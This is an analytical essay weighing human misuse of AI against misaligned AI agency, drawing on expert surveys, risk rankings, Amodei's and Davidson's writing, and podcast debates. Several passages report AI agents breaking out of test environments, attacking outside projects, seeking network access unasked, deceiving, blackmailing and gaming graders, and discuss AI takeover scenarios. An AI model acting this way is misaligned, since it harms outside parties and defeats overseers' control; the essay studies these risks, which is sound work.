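For the economy, whether a job requires consciousness matters more than whether a computer can be conscious. Even if no computer ever can be, that protects only the jobs that require consciousness. VanRullen lists mental functions that may depend on it, but no one has shown that they do. For work that AI already does, the question no longer affects the outcome. If a system drafts insurance letters as well as a junior employee, the employer saves the same amount whether the system has the inner experience the work requires or the work requires none.

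VanRullen also finds it conceivable that conscious AI might be safer because it could feel empathy for people. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) argues, however, that a conscious AI that understood human values could still be unsafe. Empathy would probably do even less to prevent job losses. Employers are conscious, and many care about their staff, but they still automate when a competitor can undercut them.

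### Belief in machine feelings and moral claims

People may also change what they buy because they believe an AI has feelings, whether or not it does. VanRullen calls one version of this the "Her" scenario, after the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with his AI assistant. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month for an AI companion, and one in ten keeps paying only because they think it would suffer if they left. That belief is worth $240 million a year to the company, which gives it a reason to encourage the belief. Believing that AI has no feelings could protect human jobs, since a patient who wants a therapist with feelings may refuse an AI one even if its advice is just as good.

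These beliefs seem to matter much more in arguments about companionship than about employment. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about AI and jobs differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Values and definitions of genuine human connection played a larger part when the subject was relationships. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman and Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companion company Replika, differed over whether a benefit counts in the same way if it comes from an artificial partner. Huberman did not dispute the measured reductions in loneliness that Kuyda cited.

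If AI systems were conscious, they might also have moral claims on us. A note in *Human Compatible* acknowledges that consciousness would affect how we ought to treat machines, and that we are largely unprepared for the questions this would raise. Recognising such claims could slow automation. If the law required firms to look after their AI systems' welfare, the cost would act like a tax on automation and could make human workers the cheaper choice again.

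*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) warns that an AI might come to see itself as a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more well-being from resources than anyone else that it seems right to give it everything. An AI that believed this, or a company that believed it about its AI, might favour machines over people in all circumstances. The AI would be following a moral principle that its developers may have taught it, so it would not have gone rogue. The paper proposes building AI that is provably non-conscious and has good reason to believe so. That would require a test for consciousness that we don't have, and a system could still be mistaken about itself.

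VanRullen points out that people could be wrong about whether their AI has feelings in two ways, which call for opposite responses. People who wrongly believe it has feelings need to hear that it only seems conscious, while people who wrongly believe it has none may be mistreating it on a large scale and need to hear that it deserves moral consideration. Scientists cannot yet say which error we are making. VanRullen thinks current systems are probably not conscious, because they learn words mainly from other words and not through perception and action. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* (2025) argues that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced systems are conscious.

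An AI can disrupt an economy without any inner experience, so governments can deal with automation, unstable markets and pricing software before settling whether AI systems have such experience. They would need an answer, or at least a policy for acting without one, if they had to decide whether an AI system's own interests should count when a firm uses it.

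## How researchers rank the risks in surveys

The AI catastrophes that people fear most have not happened, so nobody can compare human misuse with misaligned machine agency by counting past disasters. Several groups have instead asked researchers for their judgement. Two surveys published in 2026 ranked misuse higher, one by a wide margin and the other by less than the margin of error. Much of that difference comes from the surveys' choice of respondents, question wording and risk categories.

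### The Delphi study

In the most detailed comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets experts clear up misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most senior. The study ran in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

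For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused a global collapse of democracy.

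The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks. The first misalignment figure, 17%, is the sum of the 9% that remained with mitigations and the eight points that they removed. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) come from PPC Land, a trade news site.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
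| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The researchers warn against combining these chances into a single figure because the categories overlap, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If a company rushed out a model that criminals then used to shut down a continent's power grid, the disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. So it would also be a mistake to add up the misuse risks and compare the total with one for machine agency.

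### Weapons, power and misalignment

The fairest comparison in the study is of misalignment with weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Weapons and cyberattacks are four points ahead of misalignment under business as usual and three points ahead with mitigations. The lead is narrow, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) includes the figure for misalignment. The two averages also come from partly different people, since the experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks.

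Panellists also disagreed strongly about misalignment, which the average doesn't show. Some found it implausible in current kinds of AI system, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". If half of a panel said 2% and the other half said 32%, the average would be 17%, although nobody believed that number. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization, than about risks such as cybercrime.

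Power centralization, at 18%, is hard to assign to either side. The category covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources among those who own or control powerful systems. A coup of the kind Davidson and his co-authors describe would be human misuse. But a company could become dominant simply because customers prefer its products, which would be closer to structural harm.

The experts estimated that "pragmatic" mitigations would remove nearly half of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, 43% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% of the risk from power centralization. These percentages show how optimistic the experts were, but they are only weak evidence that misalignment has the highest *reducibility*, meaning how much of a risk a given effort would remove. The team deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another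 a strict licensing system. The team also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

The study's headline results can also make the gap look bigger than it is. They list five risks that stay above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. Misalignment is missing because it fell to 9%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, with no special meaning, and misalignment would have made the list at a cut-off of 8%.

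### The panel's top risk and who should deal with it

Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.5%, but that figure doesn't show whether human misuse or machine agency is the greater risk. The category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves. Under the study's definition, the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or unintended failures.

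The experts' single figure for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, would cover an AI system that helped to create a deadly virus, whether a terrorist had asked for the virus or the system was pursuing its own objective. Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, but they acknowledge that help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. One panellist explained the risk from dangerous capabilities by pointing to the potential for "catastrophic misuse", so at least part of the 21.5% reflects fear of what people might do with AI, though the ratings don't show how large that part is.

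The panel was much clearer about who should address the risks. It gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, typically rating them 4 or 5 out of 5. It gave users and the public a moderate rating at most. The experts agreed especially often about the developers' responsibility when the risk was malicious use or a failure of the AI system itself.

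Developers can be held responsible for malicious use even though the user commits the crime, because the question covered who ought to address a risk and who has the skills to do so, as well as who contributes to it. One panellist disagreed with the emphasis on developers, arguing in a comment about discrimination that if manufacturers had to answer for knife crime, they would end up making only blunt knives.

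Someone who fears misuse most and someone who fears misalignment most can therefore both want stricter rules for the same few companies.

### What 3,718 researchers wrote down

A much larger survey found a wider lead for human misuse. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 AI researchers. The University College London team had emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and the response rate was 7.6%. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the responses between 20 June and 22 July 2024.

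In one survey question, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk, which they took as a corrective to the attention such risks get in the media and in policy.

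That figure understates concern about machine agency, because the team put some similar worries in other categories. An answer about making important decisions with AI that might not share our interests went under "alignment and control" (4.0%), and one about humans losing power as AI becomes more capable went under "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 8.4%. Malicious use and misuse add up to 20.5%, more than twice as much.

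But someone else could reasonably group the answers differently. The table shows the grouping above, then two others, one that I chose to favour each side.

| Grouping | Human use | Machine agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main grouping | 20.5%: malicious use, misuse | 8.4%: alignment and control, existential risk, disempowerment |
| Favours machine agency | 10.6%: malicious use only | 12.0%: the three above, plus advanced AI and unspecified safety fears |
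| Favours human use | 36.0%: malicious use, misuse, misinformation, power concentration, manipulation, fraud | 3.4%: existential risk only |

Depending on the grouping, the same answers can put human use ten times higher than machine agency or slightly lower. The main grouping seems the most sensible of the three, but it has two weaknesses.

An answer in more than one category counts more than once when we add the shares. Across the whole survey, the published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 categories. This makes little difference to the figure for human use. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Those four shares add up to 26.8%, so double counting adds only about two points. At least 18% or so of the answers therefore mentioned malicious use or misuse, still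 more than twice the 8.4% for machine agency.

The other, more serious weakness is that the team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes honest mistakes. A doctor who trusts a chatbot to calculate a dose it can't calculate is misusing AI in this sense, but doesn't intend harm. Yet one respondent in this category worried about AI "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious. The true share for deliberate misuse is probably between 10.6% and 20.5%.

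The researchers' worries also depended on what they expected AI to become. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of those, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among the rest, the figures were 1% and 10%. Some of the disagreement over which risk is larger therefore reflects different expectations about how capable AI will be.

Although these researchers had worries about AI, about 87% thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

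### Earlier surveys of AI researchers

In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) report responses from 75 specialists in AI safety and governance. They asked the specialists to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. Three of the five main scenarios involved AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives, either in a sudden takeover or over a longer period. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. The specialists disagreed widely, had little confidence in their estimates and did not settle on one scenario as the most likely.

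For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, asked how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved. Scenarios in which people misuse AI ranked high. About 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations.

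Another part of the same survey makes machine agency look more important. Some respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

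O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hid how uncertain and diverse their views are. The results for extinction support this objection, because a change of wording doubled the median. But an open question about people's greatest worry counts only first choices, so loss of control would get 0% even if every researcher considered it the second-greatest danger.

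### How the design of a survey changes the order

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the experts and their answers are the same. The Delphi study ranks its five most severe risks by average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each level of harm, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adds up the results. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm (level 4) would score 4.0. A risk with a 30% chance of catastrophe (level 5) and a 70% chance of negligible harm (level 1) would score 2.2, although many people would fear it more.

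Misalignment's rank depends on the measure. False information is among the top five risks by average severity and misalignment is not, but researchers give misalignment a higher chance of causing catastrophe, at about 17% compared with 12.8% for false information.

A financial threshold for catastrophe probably also raises misuse in the ranking. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years, and this wording doesn't require a single disaster. An expert could reasonably conclude that AI-assisted cybercrime costing $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold by 2030. Losses from theft and fraud can add up in this way, whereas the usual fear about misalignment is of one very large event.

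Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Even the highest is less than a sixtieth of the Delphi study's 21.5%. The gap may partly reflect who took part, because AI specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

Respondents also tend to rank misuse higher when a survey asks about a short period, because criminals and governments can already misuse AI, while a takeover by misaligned systems would need more capable AI than exists today. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 2% every year, while the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 0.5% in the first year and rises by half a percentage point each year. Misuse is then the larger risk over five years, at about 10% compared with 7% for misalignment,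 but over ten years misalignment is larger, at about 24% compared with 18%. Two experts with these same beliefs would give opposite rankings if one survey asked about the period to 2030 and the other about the period to 2035.

Splitting a danger into several categories can lower its rank in a survey. If 60 of 100 researchers name some kind of misuse as their greatest worry and 40 name misalignment, misuse ranks first. But if the survey divides the misuse votes equally among weapons, fraud and disinformation, each gets 20 and misalignment ranks first. The MIT taxonomy does split misuse into three such categories and has only one for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues did roughly the opposite. Three of their five scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong objectives, so such systems would have received 60% of the blame if the specialists had considered all five scenarios equally likely.

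The order also depends on who answers. In the severity ratings, specialists judged risks in their own fields, such as misalignment or weapons, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own field. A separate question let all the Delphi experts choose up to three top concerns from the full list of risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five.

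The imbalance is even greater in what the largest companies say publicly. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. It found that 35% of the companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, 2% acknowledged misalignment and none acknowledged power centralization. The number of companies that acknowledged a risk had no clear relationship to how severe the Delphi experts considered it.

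Even among companies that build general-purpose AI, 11 of 13 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment. The sample covered only publicly listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which discuss misalignment often. Companies also tend to report risks that threaten their own finances, so their silence about misalignment doesn't mean they think it's unlikely.

### What happened after the experts answered

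The researchers in the London survey answered before most people had used an AI agent that could work alone for hours. The Delphi experts had more evidence, because by their first round Anthropic had reported that a criminal had used its coding agent for extortion. There was much less evidence of loss of control. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cited a broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities for it, but reported no agreement about how likely it was later.

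The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before the main incidents of 2026. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department peaked in February. That summer, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

One Delphi panellist doubted that any AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals "yet". Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents worked to get better internet access without being told to. The panellist might now rate misalignment higher, or might reply that the agents sought the access only for the hacking tasks people had set them.

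It isn't clear how the ranking would change if the panel met again. The incidents with AI agents make misalignment easier to take seriously, but they caused far less than $100 billion of damage. The Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses" could also have made some experts more worried about what governments will do with AI. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating such surveys to track how expert judgement changes as AI becomes more capable.

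## The arguments for putting one risk before the other

The surveys mainly asked how big each risk is. Someone with money or staff to assign also needs to know how much of a risk they would remove, and at what cost. A simple formula combines these questions:

*Value of an effort = (fall in the probability of a harm × size of the harm) ÷ cost of the effort*

Suppose two disasters would each kill a million people. The first has a 5% chance of happening, and $100 million would reduce that to 4%. This saves 10,000 lives on average, at $10,000 each. The second has a 50% chance, but the same money would only reduce it to 49.9%, which saves 1,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each. The money does ten times as much good when spent on preventing the first disaster, even though the second is ten times as likely.

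### When the larger risk comes second

The Delphi panel's estimates show that the most likely risk may not be the one to address first. Before mitigation, the panel rated catastrophe from power centralization most likely, followed by misalignment and then competitive dynamics. It estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the probability by seven percentage points for power centralization, eight for misalignment and about ten for competitive dynamics. If the three catastrophes were equally bad and the mitigations cost the same, competitive dynamics would come first and power centralization last.

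The one-point difference between power centralization and misalignment is far too small to rely on, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralization's starting figure of 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Their order would also flip if measures against misalignment cost 15% more. Saeri and colleagues didn't measure cost or how easily each risk can be reduced. They say a larger fall might mean that experts think a risk is easier to reduce, that mitigations are already under way, or that a higher starting figure leaves more room to fall. The last explanation hardly applies to these three risks, which started within two points of one another, but the ratings can't be used to distinguish between the other two.

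The ISO 31000 standard for risk management, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, instead advises ranking risks by their impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. The biggest risk would then receive the most effort even if nobody knew how to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate might call for a different response, such as restricting AI deployment.

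### Whether AI would act unasked

Many people put misuse first because they see AI as a tool, so any danger comes from its users. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed a detailed version of this view. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and object to treating it as something like a separate species.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss misalignment as one risk among several, but they expect people and organisations to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that one that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail long before then. Misuse is harder to screen out. A model that drafts a persuasive email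 often lacks the information to determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they want most defences to be outside the model, for example in email filters.

This is part of what they call *resilience*, spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to take decades and judged that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track", with work still to do. Narayanan and Kapoor are more urgent in a later reply to a critic, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to resort to nonproliferation, limiting who can have powerful AI. They think this would be more burdensome and less effective, because it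 relies on a single chokepoint.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their argument that AI will affect jobs slowly is separate from their argument about safety, and some readers accept only the first. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

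The separation matters because slow adoption only protects against harms that depend on adoption. A hospital may take years to trust an agent with its wards, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had put them in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor's side could reply that ordinary defences kept the damage small that summer, as when a software maintainer didn't accept Mythos 5's malicious code. So these incidents are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI only does what people direct it to do than against the claim that society can cope.

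Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, take the opposite view. Hinton accepts a version of the argument from instrumental goals, and in December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years. Bengio and several co-authors argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from agency itself. They proposed building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This proposal addresses a danger that wouldn't exist if AI were only a tool in people's hands. Both men also worry about misuse, so they differ from Narayanan and Kapoor mainly in how likely they think people are to lose control of AI.

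Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the extreme versions of both positions in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The first is that AI can't do anything dangerous unprompted because developers train it to do what people ask. He replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training them is more like growing something than building it. The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He says that people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument assumes that a model consistently pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex.

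The position Amodei finds plausible doesn't depend on a particular account of why AI would seek power. Models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. Mythos 5's references to "personas" six months later were similar, though probably not an honest mistake. This position is easier to defend than the seven-step argument from instrumental goals, because it doesn't require a system to maximise anything. But it is harder to turn into a probability, since no one knows what fraction of strange behaviours will be both lasting and dangerous.

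### Amodei's order

The essay also contains one of the clearest orderings of the risks by the head of an AI company. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and work at least ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser, he says, should worry about five things:

1. Autonomy: what the country wants, and whether it could dominate the world.
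2. Misuse for destruction: whether terrorists or others could use its people as mercenaries.
3. Misuse for seizing power: whether a dictator or company that controls it could dominate everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: whether it could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth just by taking part in the economy.
5. Indirect effects: whether the rapid changes it brings could destabilise the world.

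Machine agency comes first on this list because of how the thought experiment is set up. The second question assumes that the country follows instructions, and the fourth assumes that it isn't a security threat in any of the earlier ways, so autonomy has to come before both. This is a good reason to think about autonomy early, but it isn't evidence that autonomy is the largest risk. Amodei says that nothing in the essay is meant to express likelihood.

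Amodei also wants governments to begin with limited rules that do little collateral damage and to go further only if stronger evidence of danger appears. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

### No second chance, or no way out

Even if misuse is more likely, misaligned agency could deserve priority if its worst outcome is more severe. The usual argument is that humanity could recover from most crimes and even most wars, but not from a hostile AI takeover.

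Koçak and colleagues compare the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who made this argument on Lex Fridman's podcast, with LeCun, who argued in another episode that AI's dangers are manageable. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go. He compares this process to the development of turbojets, which became safe over decades of refinement. If some systems go rogue, he says, people can use good ones against them.

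Yampolskiy's standard seems too strict, because people can accept a small risk, and the risk may shrink over time. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is 1% a year. If the risk stays there, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If engineers halve the annual risk every ten years, the chance rises to about 82%. But LeCun's comparison with turbojets is weak here, because engineers learned from turbojets that failed, and nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. They would have to learn from smaller failures, such as those of 2026, which are useful only if they resemble the fatal one closely enough.

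Misuse could also be irreversible. An engineered virus could kill as many people whether a terrorist asks an AI system to make it or the system makes it unasked. AI might also help a dictatorship last. Ordinary dictatorships often fall when the ruler dies, the army defects or the public revolts. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If AI guards replaced the army and AI administrators carried out the ruler's wishes after his death, the annual chance of falling might drop to 0.1%, which would give the regime about a 90% chance of lasting a century.

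If either a human or an AI takeover could be permanent, the harm from each depends on what the winner would do with the power. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, considers this in a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson observes that current models are kinder and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness, whereas developers can watch a model constantly and try to reward only good behaviour. But the people or AI systems that would seize power are probably worse than average, so comparing the average person with the average AI system is a mistake. Davidson thinks adjusting for this could count more heavily against AI, since we know less about what its values will be.

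A made-up example shows why. Suppose the moral scores of people and of AI systems each follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. Any person or AI system that scores below −1 tries to take over, which is about 16% of each group. The people who try score about −1.5 on average, and the AI systems that try score about −2.1. So the AI systems that try to take over are worse on average than the people who do, even though AI systems as a whole score higher.

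Davidson gives several reasons to discount this result. Whether a system seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it accepts human correction, and training could fail to teach it to accept correction while still giving it fairly good values. People who seize power are especially likely to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in a machine. Davidson also expects that a system clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

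Davidson himself raises the main caveat, which is that future models will probably learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. A system with the resulting drives might use its power for something of almost no value to people.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one critic argued that reinforcement learning routinely produces goals that the trainers never wanted, as in the video-game experiment with the coin, and that these goals may not make sense to humans. The critic also said that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead. Under a human dictatorship, the critic argued, people would at least survive, and things could later improve.

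Another participant doubted that this would protect us. Past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable AI companions might not need people. The critic answered that most human desires involve other humans, even the desire to have everyone cowering in fear, and guessed that AI substitutes wouldn't satisfy those desires.

The o3 experiments make Davidson's caveat more serious, because a model that seems kind in training may only be doing what its grader rewards. Still, neither the o3 tests nor the Mythos 5 incident can show what a system would do with lasting power. The critics' point about extinction is the strongest in the exchange, because it requires only that a misaligned system is more likely than a human ruler to leave nobody alive. It doesn't depend on a guess about the average dictator's character.

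One reply also argued that someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where alignment narrowly fails with one where it narrowly succeeds, rather than the average failure with the average success. A nearly aligned system would be more likely to keep some human values, which would make the gap between the two outcomes smaller.

### Present harms and early preparation

Criminals already use AI for extortion and sexual deepfakes, so work against misuse can help people now. Suppose a $50 million programme would reliably prevent $500 million of fraud, a return of $10 for every dollar. A $1 billion programme that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point has the same expected return. The fraud programme's planners can measure its results within a year or two. But if the other programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by only half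 as much as its planners estimated, they may never find out, and the money would have done twice as much good against fraud.

Another argument based on timing applies even to people who care only about the largest catastrophes. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a forum post written before GPT-4, argued that people would deliberately use weaker systems for harm before anyone built one capable of taking over, so humanity would have to survive misuse before it could face misalignment. The post started from an estimate of a 15% chance that misalignment would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built human-level AI, and argued that the true figure was well below 5%.

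That is a very large correction. Misuse alone would bring 15% down to 5% only if it had a two-thirds chance of destroying humanity or stopping AI development first. The post's author also expected work against misuse to make alignment easier, and the difficulty of controlling misuse to slow AI research. One commenter objected that harm from weaker systems would itself have to be existential to prevent the later danger. The author replied that someone who ordered each new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity would surely cause trouble somewhat earlier than someone who gave an innocent order. The commenter thought the two would happen so close together that preventing the first would gain almost no time.

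The post's prediction has proved partly right. The extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025 came before the known cases of agents attacking outsiders without being told to, but only by months. None of these cases was remotely existential, so they provide little evidence about the gap between the worst versions of the two risks.

The case for starting on misalignment early depends on how long a solution takes. If reliable methods need ten years of research and dangerous systems arrive in seven, money spent in the seventh year will reduce the probability of harm by almost nothing. The counterargument is that early researchers may study the wrong thing, while later ones can examine the systems that pose the danger. Some of Fridman's guests went further and said that if superintelligence is centuries away, nothing we do now is likely to affect it. Researchers can now study real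 agents that deceive people to finish a task, which makes the guests' argument much weaker and also weakens the first objection.

It is harder to judge which risk is easier to reduce. One Delphi panellist called power centralization perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the companies that develop AI are often among those best placed to profit from it. Developers have more reason to prevent misalignment, since a system that ignores its users is a poor product and one that seizes power would take power from developers too. This suggests that misalignment may be easier to reduce, but also that companies will do some of the work anyway, so an outside donor's money might achieve more elsewhere. However, a company's incentive to prevent misalignment is limited, because the company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and a rival may release its product first.

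In the formula, neglect affects cost, because the first people to work on a problem usually find the cheapest improvements. Suppose every doubling of spending on a risk reduces it by one percentage point. The next point costs $10 million if the field now spends $10 million a year, but $100 million if it spends $100 million. The forum post claimed that investment in AI safety was heavily weighted towards alignment, which would favour putting misuse first, but it gave no figures. Misuse would also look less neglected if the count included police forces, banks' fraud departments and makers of spam filters, which all work against it without calling their work AI safety, whereas hardly anyone outside the field works on alignment.

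### Arguments from 493 podcast episodes

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of claim divide people. They used episodes 1 to 493 of Fridman's podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and filled in premises the guest had left unstated.

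This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest and found that 82% of the pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests settled the others.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
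| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises, while values made up about a ninth. The guests mostly disagreed about the probability in the formula, and hardly at all about whether extinction would be bad.

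The researchers also grouped the arguments by how the harm would come about or be avoided. One group concerned whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI agency. The most common argument on the optimistic side, made by eight guests, was that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. Another four said that the real risk is AI amplifying existing problems such as fraud, bias and inequality.

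The pessimists under this question also mostly feared human misuse of AI. Seven said a few states or organisations would use AI to control whole populations, perhaps permanently, and three said it would help malevolent people cause a catastrophe. Two wanted better-informed governance. Four other arguments came up once each, including the militarisation of robots and the premature release of open models. The sides disagreed about whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it.

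These counts can't show which danger the guests feared more, because most of the arguments about machine agency appear under other questions. For example, twelve guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate or displace humanity, and ten argued that self-improving AI would escape control. The labels can also mislead, because a guest who expects people to do terrible things with AI counts as an optimist about existential risk if they don't expect the AI to act on its own.

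The corpus is one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, so the number of guests who make an argument doesn't indicate how common or how good it is. The episodes also span eight years in which AI changed greatly. If the models compare a guest from 2019 with one from 2026, the two guests' forecasts may differ partly because the later guest had seen seven more years of AI development.

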